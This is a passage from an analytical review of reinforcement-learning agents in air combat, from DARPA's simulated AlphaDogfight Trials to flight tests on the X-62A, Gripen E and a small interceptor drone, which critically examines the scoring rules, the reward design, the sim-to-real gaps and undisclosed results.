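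Doppalapudi and colleagues also don't report how many healthy machines each defender isolated, or the total reward, which would have included a penalty for isolating them. A defender that disconnected half the company's machines could score very well on the measures they do report. The language model may have isolated few healthy machines, but we can't tell from these figures.

All the defenders in these studies faced simple simulated attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody was actively defending that network, and a set-up error gave the models more access than intended. However, the models devised new techniques as they went, which a scripted attacker cannot do.

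## Air combat in simulation: the AlphaDogfight Trials

A program that flies a fighter has to adjust several controls many times a second, whereas a network defender picks one action at a time from a list. The program can lose the fight if its aim is off by a degree or two. DARPA set up the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 to test whether an AI agent could learn to fly this way. Programs flew simulated F-16s against each other and finally against human pilots. The trials were preparation for Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA programme to automate dogfighting and build pilots' trust in the automation.

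### The simulator and the test opponents

DARPA chose eight teams: the large defence contractor Lockheed Martin, a research institute at Georgia Tech, Heron Systems, Aurora Flight Sciences, PhysicsAI, SoarTech, EpiSys Science and Perspecta Labs. The teams could use any method, from hand-written rules to pure machine learning, and there was no prize money. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) says that the teams had less than a year.

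The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events. In the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams fought programs that APL had written. The final took place online in August 2020. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that at the first trial the agents struggled just to fly the aircraft, but by the second their flying looked to pilots a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres.

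The simulator used JSBSim, open-source software that calculates how an aircraft moves and rotates in response to its controls. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up from the Lockheed Martin team's point of view. An agent could set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. It received the exact position, speed, orientation and health of both aircraft. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it descended below 1,000 feet, a limit known as the hard deck. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

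DeMay and colleagues, who ran the trials at APL, describe test opponents of increasing skill. The weakest, Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. Rosie made small changes of height and speed at set times. BUD FSM recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response, and was roughly equivalent to a novice pilot. The strongest, AlphaMav0, had learned entirely through self-play and represented an expert.

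APL trained its learned opponents in a system called the Coliseum. The newest agent fights stored copies of its predecessors, and once it wins often enough, the system stores a copy of it too and starts the next round. Each copy has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess, and the system picks highly rated copies more often as opponents. As in fictitious play, the agent keeps training against old policies, but the Coliseum lacks that method's guarantee because it favours strong opponents instead of averaging over all earlier policies.

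The Coliseum also used curriculum learning, moving the starting task a step closer to the real fight each time the agent reached the target win rate. DeMay and colleagues prefer this to reward shaping, which they say can encourage unintended behaviour and limit what the agent discovers. Lockheed Martin relied heavily on reward shaping, and its results show both the benefits and the risks.

### Why the scoring favoured head-on attacks

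No aircraft in the trials fired a bullet. Each had an invisible cone extending from its nose, one degree to either side, and it damaged the opponent whenever the opponent was inside the cone and between 500 and 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres). The damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

where $d$ is the distance in feet. At 1,000 feet the rate is 0.8, and at 2,500 feet it is 0.2. One second of accurate aim at the shorter distance is therefore worth four seconds at the longer one. Closer than 500 feet, the damage drops to zero.

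A pilot normally tries to get behind an opponent, where the pilot can keep a gun aimed at the target for a long time and the opponent can't shoot back. That takes many turns, and if both pilots are good, it may never happen. A head-on attack is possible as soon as the two aircraft turn towards each other. If both fly at 500 miles an hour, they close at about 1,470 feet per second and pass through the whole damage zone in 1.7 seconds.

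During those 1.7 seconds, both aircraft do damage at the same rate whenever they are on target, because the rate depends on the distance between them. The winner is the one that stays on target longer, especially near the end. With steady aim and constant speed, 36% of the total damage comes from the last 500 feet of the zone. But the cone is only about 17 feet across at 500 feet, compared with 105 feet at 3,000, so aim must be most exact where it does the most damage. A program that receives perfect data and corrects its course many times a second has a large advantage here.

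The contest was also simpler than firing a real gun, because an aircraft only had to point straight at its opponent. A pilot with a real gun has to aim ahead of a moving target, since bullets take time to arrive, and has to decide when to pull the trigger.

### How Lockheed Martin's agent worked

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, consisted of four neural networks. Three were low-level policies that could each fly the aircraft and fight alone, making 50 decisions a second. The fourth, the policy selector, chose 10 times a second which of the three would control the aircraft. The team trained all four with soft actor-critic.

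| Low-level policy | What its reward favoured | Starting positions in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control Zone | Getting behind the opponent and staying there | Half random, half with one aircraft already in the other's damage zone |
| Aggressive Shooter | Pointing at the opponent from any direction, with about twice the reward for a hit near 1,000 feet as for one near 2,900 | All with one aircraft in the other's damage zone |
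| Conservative Shooter | Pointing at the opponent from any direction, with no bonus for hitting from closer in | All with one aircraft in the other's damage zone |

The main difference between the Control Zone policy and the two shooters lies in one term of the reward. For Control Zone, this term is

$$r_{\text{position}} = (\theta - 2)\,S(\phi) - \theta + 1$$

Here $\theta$ measures how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent, from 0 (straight at it) to 1 (directly away). The angle $\phi$ measures the agent's position around the opponent, from 0 (directly behind) to 1 (directly in front). $S$ rises smoothly from near 0 when the agent is behind the opponent to near 1 when it is in front.

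When the agent is behind the opponent, the formula reduces to roughly $1 - \theta$, so the agent earns nearly a full point for aiming at the opponent's tail. When the agent is in front, the formula gives about −1 wherever the agent points, so a head-on attack gets the worst possible score on this term.

The shooters instead have $-\theta^{4/9}$, which depends only on aim, not position. Pointing 1.8 degrees off target loses 0.13 points and pointing 18 degrees off loses 0.36, so even a small error matters. Pope and colleagues report that these policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

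Other terms reward hits and penalise being hit or flying too low. The height penalty starts at about 1,300 feet, which leaves a margin above the hard deck. Control Zone also earns points for closing in from behind and has a penalty meant to stop it from overshooting.

The agent receives reward from the position terms for as long as it holds a good position, so there is a risk, as described earlier, that it will follow its opponent and never attack. The selector's reward reduces this risk because it comes mostly from hitting the opponent and avoiding being hit. The team also froze the three low-level policies before training the selector, so that it didn't have to learn to use policies that kept changing.

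### Training and testing PHANG-MAN

The agent first fought easy scripted opponents. Once it won more than it lost, the team added harder ones, including earlier versions of PHANG-MAN, single low-level policies and imitations of rival teams' agents. There were about thirty opponents, plus the current agent itself.

After 100 fights against each opponent, the training program began choosing opponents according to recent results, so that difficult ones came up more often. Each opponent's chance of appearing was kept between 0.2% and 11.7%. The lower limit keeps the agent from forgetting how to beat an old opponent, and the upper limit keeps it from specialising in one. The opponent pool is much like the weighted one in PoolFlip.

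A low-level policy took up to a month to reach its best performance, and a selector took up to a week. The team used cloud machines with 64 processor cores and eight graphics processors each. The detailed flight simulation slowed training more than the neural networks did, and one machine could run only 21 copies of the simulation at once.

Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of the complete agent, each in 100 fights against each of three opponents. The first version won 52 more fights than it lost, and the version they submitted had a margin of 134. In a later version, they trained the selector only on hits given and received, without the penalties for aiming badly or flying low, and the margin fell to 91. When they restored those penalties in two further versions, it rose to 119 and 126. The versions differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties,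 but it suggests that shaping helped even at the top level.

### A difference of one in a million

Pope and colleagues noticed that the same agent, starting from the same position, could get very different results on two kinds of graphics processor. The networks, their inputs and the surrounding software were identical, but the networks' outputs differed by about one part in a million. The team suspects that the processors round numbers differently, but didn't confirm it.

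A difference that small has no direct effect on the flight, but the agent acts 50 times a second, and each action slightly changes what it observes next. After a few hundred steps the two simulated aircraft could be in quite different places, and in some cases the agent won a fight on one processor and lost the same fight on the other.

To fix this, the team retrained the policies with observations cut to six decimal places and actions cut to two. If one processor calculates a control setting of 0.512345 and another calculates 0.512346, both now send 0.51. Two nearly equal values can still fall on either side of a cut-off, but with a difference of one millionth, this would happen to roughly one value in 10,000. The coarser controls did no obvious harm to performance, as the submitted version used them throughout and had the best results of all.

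An agent's test results depend partly on the computer it runs on, so engineers need to repeat their tests on the processor that the aircraft will carry.

### How Heron Systems won

Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, also started with soft actor-critic. Its vice president, Brett Darcey, says in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the agent stopped improving and the team then switched to PPO and started training again. Progress resumed, which Darcey takes as proof that the algorithm was the problem. But the team had learned a lot by then, so other changes may have contributed.

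The agent, Falco, trained in a league modelled on the one DeepMind used for its StarCraft II program. According to Aviation Week, the league had 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Falco's own reward depended mainly on its distance from the opponent and how directly it faced the opponent.

Falco learned to attack head-on without being instructed to. According to Darcey, as the agents in the league became good at conventional manoeuvres, their fights increasingly ended in draws. Agents that fired on the first pass won more often, and Heron selected the winners.

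In the knockout rounds on the last day, Falco beat Aurora's agent 17–2 and PHANG-MAN 16–4. Over the three-day event, the Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Falco.

The two finalists explain the result differently. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, credits its smooth control. Falco changed its controls about 10 times a second, and Bell believes most rivals changed theirs 50 times a second. When the aircraft were nose to nose, PHANG-MAN's aim kept slipping out of the narrow cone for fractions of a second, and during those moments only Falco did damage.

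Pope and colleagues found that PHANG-MAN had scored 7% more shots than Falco, but from farther away, so each did less damage. PHANG-MAN seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet and prepare for the next pass, while Falco kept shooting. Most of the fights ended in the first exchange, with Falco barely surviving. If PHANG-MAN survived that exchange, it could usually gain the better position.

They blame two choices made in training. To give the shooter policies more practice at close quarters, they multiplied both aircraft's health by ten, and the agent learned to act as if there would always be another pass. They also left the opponent's health out of the agent's observations, so the agent couldn't detect when one more hit would win.

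Their published reward formulas suggest a third cause, which they don't mention. The reward for a hit shrinks at short range, and at 800 feet it is about 2% of its full value, while the penalty for being hit is still almost full. An agent trained this way has a strong incentive to break off at 800 feet. In the competition, however, the damage rate kept rising down to 500 feet, and about 23% of the damage available in a head-on pass came between 800 and 500 feet. Since Falco often survived with very little health, damage at that range may have decided several fights.

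### Two separate 5–0 wins over human pilots

Falco then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes him as a District of Columbia Air National Guard member who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. He wore a virtual-reality headset and used replica controls.

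Falco and Banger fought five times from neutral positions, and Falco won all five. An article in The War Zone by the commander of a US Navy fighter squadron counts 15 valid gun attacks by Falco and none by Banger. Banger lasted longer with each fight. In the fifth, he avoided the early head-on shots and took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was sensible, because Heron's earlier agents had flown through the hard deck almost half the times they were on the defensive, but Heron had since trained Falco not to.

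In a separate match, PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0. Falco's match was the public main event, though people sometimes conflate the two results. PHANG-MAN was clearly the weaker agent, having lost 16 of its 20 fights with Falco, yet both got the same perfect score against human experts. That score is therefore a poor measure of how good either one was. The section on measurement discusses how much five wins can prove statistically.

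Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (2021) reports that a human beat Falco once in early 2021. Sungho, a video-game player with the call sign Ace, had won an online dogfighting tournament. He lost the first several fights against Falco but kept refining his approach and shot it down once in five fights. Heron said he had shown an ability to adapt in real time that AI did not yet have. One kill could have been luck, but it is what one would expect when a person can study a fixed policy.

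### Four billion what?

Reports of the trials often say that Falco had trained in four billion dogfights. DIGIT refers to more than four billion simulations, and Aviation Week mentions both four billion training examples and billions of dogfights.

When Overt Defense asked him, Darcey said instead that the four billion were steps, each of which he thought represented a tenth of a second. That fits Falco's 10 control changes a second. A full 300-second fight takes 3,000 steps, so four billion steps would fill about 1.3 million fights of that length. Many fights end sooner, so the true number was probably several million. Four billion separate dogfights, even at only ten seconds each, would add up to more than 1,200 years of flying.

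Even the corrected figure doesn't match Darcey's statement that the agent had 31 years of flight time, because four billion tenths of a second come to only 12.7 years. The two could match if each step lasted about a quarter of a second, or if the 31 years included training that the four billion steps left out. Either way, Falco had far more practice than Banger, whose 2,000 hours amount to less than three months of continuous flying.

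### What the critics said, and how DARPA answered

The most serious objection is that Falco had perfect information. It always knew its opponent's exact position and direction of movement, even when a pilot would have lost sight of the other aircraft. Head-on shooting depends heavily on this information. A one-degree sensor error is as large as the angle between the centre of the cone and its edge, so an agent with ordinary sensor data would miss much more often.

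The organisers tried to compensate by giving Banger a display meant to match the information Falco received. Pope and colleagues describe an icon that pointed towards the opponent whenever it was out of view. But a person can't turn a stream of numbers into stick movements several times a second, so the same information was much more useful to the agent.

The second objection concerns tactics. In US training flights, pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not fire from ahead, to avoid collisions. Falco sometimes passed within 100 feet. Banger said that years of obeying these rules had made him reluctant to fly that close, and that the agent exploited this. The rules don't apply in war, so this was partly a real weakness in how pilots train. But flying that close is dangerous in war too, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The simulator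 had no wreckage, and Pope and colleagues don't list a collision among the ways a fight could end, so Falco faced no penalty for taking this risk.

The trials differed from real combat in other ways, and some of the simplifications helped Banger. The aircraft had no missiles. Banger had the advantage of not feeling the forces of a hard turn. The Navy commander notes that the last fight included a long turn at nine times the force of gravity, and recalls needing a nap after holding that level for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge. Banger could also adapt between fights, while the rules barred Falco from learning during the event.

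The commander thought some of Falco's strengths would carry over to a real aircraft. It managed its speed and height efficiently without having to keep checking instruments, and it would not tire. Banger admitted that he trusted the AI's fine control of the aircraft.

DARPA conceded most of the objections. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, called the simulation a "limited environment". He told Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*, that the results came with many caveats. He said the aim was to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that an agent could learn basic manoeuvres, and that convincing even a couple of them would count as success. He estimated that even a perfect system would take about ten years to reach a combat fighter. Darcey agreed that Falco had a great advantage and said that a fair fight had never been the aim.

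That defence is reasonable for a modest claim, but DARPA sometimes claimed more. Its acting deputy director, David Honey, opened the final by saying that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Seven months later, in the conference slides *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, Javorsek (2021) called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance would lose to an opponent who had it. That may turn out to be true, but the trials didn't test it, because no human in them had AI assistance, and nobody had to find the enemy, identify it or fire a missile.

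### Beyond one-on-one gunfights

Later simulation studies have begun to remove these limits, usually one or two at a time. Of those mentioned in the first section, one adds missiles and countermeasures, and another restricts what each aircraft can observe.

Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, simulate teams of F-16s, again with JSBSim. Their design closely resembles PHANG-MAN's. Each aircraft has three low-level policies, for attacking, getting behind an enemy and fleeing, and a commander policy chooses between them. The researchers train the agents with a multi-agent version of PPO, using self-play and tasks of increasing difficulty. During training the algorithm can use information about the whole battle, but afterwards each aircraft decides for itself, so the same policies work for teams of any size.

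In battles of ten against ten, the agents won 80% of the time. Their opponents used the same kinds of low-level policy but chose between them at random, attacking 40% of the time, seeking position 40% and fleeing 20%. The result shows that the commander chooses better than chance, but not that the team would beat a well-coordinated enemy, since aircraft that flee at random can't reliably support each other.

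Selmonaj and colleagues also connected their agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use, so that people can fly with or against the agents from a mock cockpit. They see this as a way to train pilots and to collect data on human behaviour for the agents to learn from. They don't report how the agents fared against people.

*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) points out that fewer than 100 numbers may be enough to describe an opponent's exact state, while real sensors can produce megabits of data every second. Developers have to decide how to reduce that data to something a policy can use, and their choice affects what the policy can learn.

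Search presents a simple open-source environment for trying out such choices. An F-16 has to fly through a tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long and only four wingspans across. In one set-up, the agent receives only nine distance readings to the walls from each of the last four time steps. The program has fewer than 300 lines, and researchers can change the sensors or the task within days. Flying through a tunnel is very different from a dogfight, but a mistake still ends the flight, and the agent has to work out its situation from incomplete readings.

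DARPA's next step in this direction is a programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements. Search describes it as research on air combat with several aircraft, uncertain information and changing conditions.

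## Air combat in flight: from the X-62A to operational aircraft

In December 2022, a little over two years after the AlphaDogfight final, AI agents flew a real F-16. American and Swedish teams have since flown agents on several other military aircraft. They train these agents mostly in simulators, so each flight also tests whether the simulator was accurate.

### Where a simulator misleads a policy

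In training, a policy learns how sharply the simulated aircraft responds to each movement of the controls. If the simulator has this wrong, the policy will turn the real aircraft too much or too little. Engineers estimate the response from flight data, so the result depends on how well they measured the flight. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) reports three estimates of how fast a small drone's lift grows as its wings meet the air at a steeper angle. The value was 1.34 from a flight that relied on the autopilot's estimate of the angle, and 3.11 and 2.85 from two flights that measured it directly with a vane.

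Real cameras and radars also add errors, because they are noisy, lose the target and sometimes detect something else. Noise that varies independently from one reading to the next is fairly harmless, because a filter can average it out. Van Hamersveld and colleagues therefore also simulated long gaps with no detection and errors that persist for about a second, both of which are harder to filter.

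Each reading is also slightly old by the time the policy receives it. In one of the study's simulated engagements, the camera system took 0.06 seconds to report a target. A drone turning at 60 degrees a second would turn 3.6 degrees in that time, so the reported direction of the target would be off by the same amount. This error is larger than the scoring cone in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which extended one degree to either side.

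How often readings arrive also matters. A policy trained on 50 readings a second learns corrections that suit 0.02 seconds of flight. If the real aircraft supplies only ten a second, the policy may hold each correction five times as long before the next reading shows the effect.

Developers can't remove all of these errors, so they also train policies to tolerate them. In *domain randomisation*, the simulator randomly changes the aircraft's properties from one training flight to the next, which stops the policy from relying on any exact value. Van Hamersveld and colleagues varied these properties by up to 30%. But a policy that has to fly many slightly different aircraft usually flies each of them less well.

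### What failed on a small interceptor

Van Hamersveld and colleagues wanted to automate cheap drones that chase and destroy attack drones such as the Shahed. Their interceptor is a model aircraft with a 1.7-metre wingspan and one camera in its nose. A detection program draws a box around the target in each picture. A filter turns the boxes into an estimate of the target's position and motion, which the policy uses to set the throttle and control surfaces.

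The team trained the policy with PPO and curriculum learning. They rewarded it for getting closer to the target, keeping it in view and intercepting it early, and penalised it for harsh manoeuvres and flying close to a stall. The training targets moved and accelerated but never reacted to the interceptor, so this was a one-player problem rather than a game.

In the first flights against a real moving target, the pilot struggled to keep the target in the camera's narrow view while handing over control. When an attempt failed, the researchers could not tell whether the camera or the policy had caused the failure. They therefore replaced the real target with a simulated one. A program calculated where a drone at chosen coordinates would appear in the picture and passed a box marking that position to the filter. The rest of the system worked as before, but the detection program could no longer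 lose the target.

Some of the trouble came from the software around the policy. The policy had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second, but early flights supplied only 10 to 20, and the researchers describe matching the two rates as a key step. An early version of the policy also received the time since the engagement began. This clock restarted with every training flight in the simulator, but in the air it kept running while the pilot switched the policy's control on and off. It soon reached times far outside the training range, and the policy behaved unpredictably. The team removed the clock, which had added nothing useful.

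The simulated flight also ended when the aircraft intercepted its target, so the policy never learned what to do afterwards. In real flight, the aircraft flew through the imaginary target and then turned sharply to find it again.

| Target | Attempts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary, stationary | 6 | 5 passes through the target; 1 turned away about 70 metres short |
| Imaginary, moving at 8 metres per second | 8 | 4 approaches within 3 metres; 2 misses, by 5.6 and 7.3 metres; 2 aborted |
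| Real drone taking evasive action | 6 | 3 that the researchers count as interceptions |

Pilots broke off all three interceptions of the real drone to prevent a collision. The target's recorder failed 17 seconds after launch, so the researchers used video to estimate the distances as 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. They think the aircraft came closer than estimated in the last two cases. Against the imaginary targets, only an approach within 3 metres counted as a success. In one of the failed attempts, the detection program locked on to a bird or another aircraft, which never happened in the simulator.

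The real target was also much slower than a Shahed. The researchers assume it flew at about 54 kilometres an hour, and they put a Shahed's top speed above 250. The interceptor can reach only about 144. The flights show that the policy can steer a real aircraft towards a slow, evading one, but they don't show that it can stop the faster drones it was designed for.

In simulation, the policy intercepted 78% of rapidly accelerating targets, compared with 62% and 54% for two standard guidance methods. But against targets flying straight at 20 metres per second, it intercepted 70.2%, while the method that points the nose at the target intercepted 91.8%. The policy had trained mostly against slower targets. The researchers didn't test the standard methods in flight, so it is unclear whether the policy is better in the air.

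After the flights, the team found an error in the simulator's physics that had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy had still intercepted real targets, which the researchers take as evidence that it is robust. That seems fair, but they may have been lucky that the error made turning too hard rather than too easy. A policy that has learned to fly a sluggish aircraft may cope well with a more agile one, but one trained on an agile aircraft is less likely to cope with a sluggish one.

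The policy swung the rudder from side to side, more strongly when it estimated that the target was far away, and the team never explained why. They tested whether the swinging helped the policy judge distance, find a lost target or slow down, and found evidence against all three explanations.

### The X-62A gets a real opponent

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL each flew their own agents on it under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first. According to its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), skipping that step saved a year or more.

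The aircraft was real, but its opponents and weapons were simulated. The Aviationist (2026) counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. They used ACE's dogfighting agents and a second set of agents, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, that fought beyond visual range. ACE's programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations. DARPA has not said what these were, so outsiders can't tell whether they were as simple as a wrong update rate or harder to fix.

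ACE also studied whether pilots trusted an agent to fight while they attended to other tasks. Test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded physical reactions that might indicate trust or distrust.

In September 2023 the agents flew against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If that is their combined speed, they could have closed that distance in just over a second. The test rules required at least 1,000 feet of separation, which prevented the agents from using the closest and most damaging part of the head-on attack that Falco had used to win the simulated contest.

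Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials said the agents generally performed well but refused to give the win-loss record, citing national security. The programme manager argued that asking who won misses much of what the tests were for. ACE's main aim was to find out whether a learned agent could fly safely near another aircraft. The flights are good evidence on that question, but they don't show that the agent could beat a pilot, since nobody outside the programme knows whether it did.

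Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* states that the company's agents learned by reinforcement learning in millions of simulated dogfights a day, against a league of opponents that became steadily harder. Before flying, an agent was expected to kill its opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. The company doesn't give the scores its agents achieved. An offensive match presumably starts with the agent in the better position, so even a 90% kill rate would not mean that it beats a good pilot nine times in ten from an equal start.

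### Longer range and a production fighter

The next agent, Centaur, flew on a standard Gripen E, a fighter already in production. The German company Helsing developed Centaur, and Saab flew it over the Baltic Sea in May and June 2025 as part of Project Beyond, which the Swedish government funds. Helsing (2025) says it trains Centaur by self-play reinforcement learning and that the agent gains decades of simulated combat experience in as little as 24 hours.

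Saab made three flights. On the third, on 3 June, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D, which the Gripen E tracked with sensor data (Saab, 2025). Centaur manoeuvred the Gripen E and told its pilot when to fire simulated missiles. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) adds that an airborne early-warning aircraft gave both sides extra targeting data. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle of approach, and in some runs cut off the command-and-control data to see whether Centaur could manage without it.

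This is a better test than a fixed scenario, because the agent faced a human opponent and lost information it normally received. But Saab and Helsing have not published who won, what the Gripen D's pilot was allowed to do, or how much worse Centaur did without the extra data. Helsing calls the agent's abilities "human-level", and a Saab test pilot who flew with it said that a human pilot could no longer count on beating an AI-supported opponent. These claims may be right, but both come from the companies whose product was being tested.

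### Missiles and live sensors

Missile evasion is a narrower task than a dogfight, but the aircraft has to manoeuvre at its limits, where a simulator's aerodynamics are often least reliable. In the Have Remy project, which Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School helped to develop a missile-evasion agent and fly it on the X-62A. They flew more than 100 test points (individual planned conditions or manoeuvres). The missile must have been simulated, since the aircraft carries a crew.

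Lockheed Martin claims "robust sim-to-real transfer", according to The Aviationist. It has not said how often the agent evaded the missile or how closely its flying matched the simulation. The project included software that monitors how well an agent reproduces its simulated performance in the air, so the company probably has the figures. It reports billions of simulated missions but doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

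X-62A agents had generally received simulated sensor data until Have Heat, a later series of flights that used a real infrared sensor and a real target. In August, Lockheed Martin (2026) reported 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 training jet in eight flights. The sensor pod tracked the T-38's heat, and the agent used the data to steer the X-62A into a position to attack.

The pod sends out no signal, so the X-62A could stay electronically silent, as New Atlas notes. But heat from a distant aircraft shows its direction much more clearly than its distance. Van Hamersveld's interceptor had a similar problem with its camera. It judged distance by assuming that every target had a wingspan of about 1.7 metres, and when these estimates were badly wrong, the policy sometimes steered away from the target.

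How the agent's software dealt with this on the X-62A is not public. It is also not public whether the T-38 tried to escape or whether any attempts failed, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 27 intercepts. They do show that the agent could act repeatedly on real sensor data, which the earlier X-62A flights had not tested. Lockheed Martin again does not name the training method.

### From one test aircraft to many

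Only one X-62A exists, so the US Air Force and DARPA are converting ordinary F-16s to test several agents in the air together, under a programme called VENOM. Engineers add a kit that connects an agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. An agent was flying one of these aircraft by mid-2026, but DARPA has not described any opponent or training method. The flights mainly tested the kit. DARPA plans to use the aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme.

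The US Air Force is also buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It wants 500 ready for combat by 2032, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. One design, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, first flew with Shield AI's Hivemind software in early 2026, as Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports.

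On 26 October 2026, Hivemind flew some of these jets in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports this as a first for the programme. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), a Greek report, identifies the aircraft as two FQ-44As over the Nevada test range. That is plausible, but UA.News notes that Shield AI gave neither the number of aircraft nor the type.

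Within the same three weeks, an F-22 pilot directed one of the drones from the air. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* quotes the company on both tests. Shield AI has not described the opponent in the formation flight, which could have been another aircraft, a simulated one or a point on a map. It also hasn't said whether the tactics came from reinforcement learning. In its account of the X-62A work, the company says it uses the method "where appropriate", so the use of Hivemind doesn't by itself show that these tactics were learned that way.

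Shield AI (2026) is clearer about which aircraft were real in an earlier test for the US Navy. Hivemind flew two BQM-177A target drones over a sea range in California, while the attacking aircraft and a friendly F-18 were computer-generated. The two drones worked together to defend patrol areas. Hivemind had therefore already flown two jets in coordination before October, when it first did so with the Air Force's combat drones.

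In November 2026 Saab announced that it had flown its own agent on the Gripen E, a year and a half after it flew Helsing's. The agent controlled the aircraft in scenarios beyond visual range. Airforce Technology describes agents that build up simulated flight hours and use the results to improve their decisions against set objectives, which sounds like reinforcement learning. According to Dagens PS's *Saab*, the company says only that its agents use various techniques. Saab has published no scores and has not described an opponent. It expects the technology to enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*.

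| Test | Opponent | Does the maker name reinforcement learning? | What remains undisclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Shield AI does | How flight differed from simulation |
| X-62A, 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Shield AI does | Win-loss record |
| Centaur on Gripen E, 2025 | Crewed Gripen D on the third flight | Yes, with self-play | Results of the engagements |
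| Have Remy on X-62A, announced February 2026 | Missile, presumably simulated | No | How often the agent evaded it |
| Have Heat on X-62A, announced August 2026 | Crewed T-38 | No | The T-38's manoeuvres; any failed attempts |
| VENOM F-16, mid-2026 | None described | No | What the agent was asked to do |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft, October 2026 | None described | Not for this flight | Number and type of aircraft; results |
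| Saab's own agent on Gripen E, announced November 2026 | None described | No | Opponent and results |

Tests now use more ordinary aircraft and more realistic sensor data, but public descriptions of the opponents have become less detailed. The 2023 dogfights and Centaur's third flight are still the clearest public cases of an agent facing a human pilot in the air, and the scores of both are secret.

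### How agents change between flights

Shield AI tests an agent in three stages. The agent first flies in a detailed simulator. Engineers then connect it to real aircraft hardware on the ground (*hardware-in-the-loop* testing). It flies under supervision only after both of these stages.

The middle stage can catch faults caused by the computers. The interceptor's developers could have seen that readings were arriving too slowly if they had run the whole system on the ground at its true speed. PHANG-MAN's results differed between two graphics processors, which is another fault of this kind. Tests on ground hardware can't reveal errors in the aerodynamic model, though, because a simulator still calculates how the aircraft moves.

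Flight tests also show what an agent is like to fly against. In early X-62A tests, pilots found Shield AI's agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added this limit to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved at once, but gives no figures.

The rule isn't public, but a made-up version shows why it could help the agent's aim as well as its safety. If the aircraft may close at no more than one foot per second for every ten feet of distance, it can approach at 300 feet per second from 3,000 feet away but has to slow to 100 by 1,000 feet. Covering those 2,000 feet takes 11 seconds, compared with less than seven at a constant 300 feet per second. The agent has more time to line up the shot and is less likely to overshoot and end up in front of its opponent.

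A simulator might never have exposed this problem, just as Falco's very close passes brought no penalty in the AlphaDogfight Trials. But the limit brings human habits back into a learned policy, and a slower approach gives the opponent longer to react. Shield AI hasn't published a comparison of its agent's win rates before and after the change.

Teams make such changes quickly. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights and sometimes revised the flight control software within a day. During Have Remy, Lockheed Martin adjusted its simulator to match what the aircraft had done and sent out updated agents within hours. Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day.

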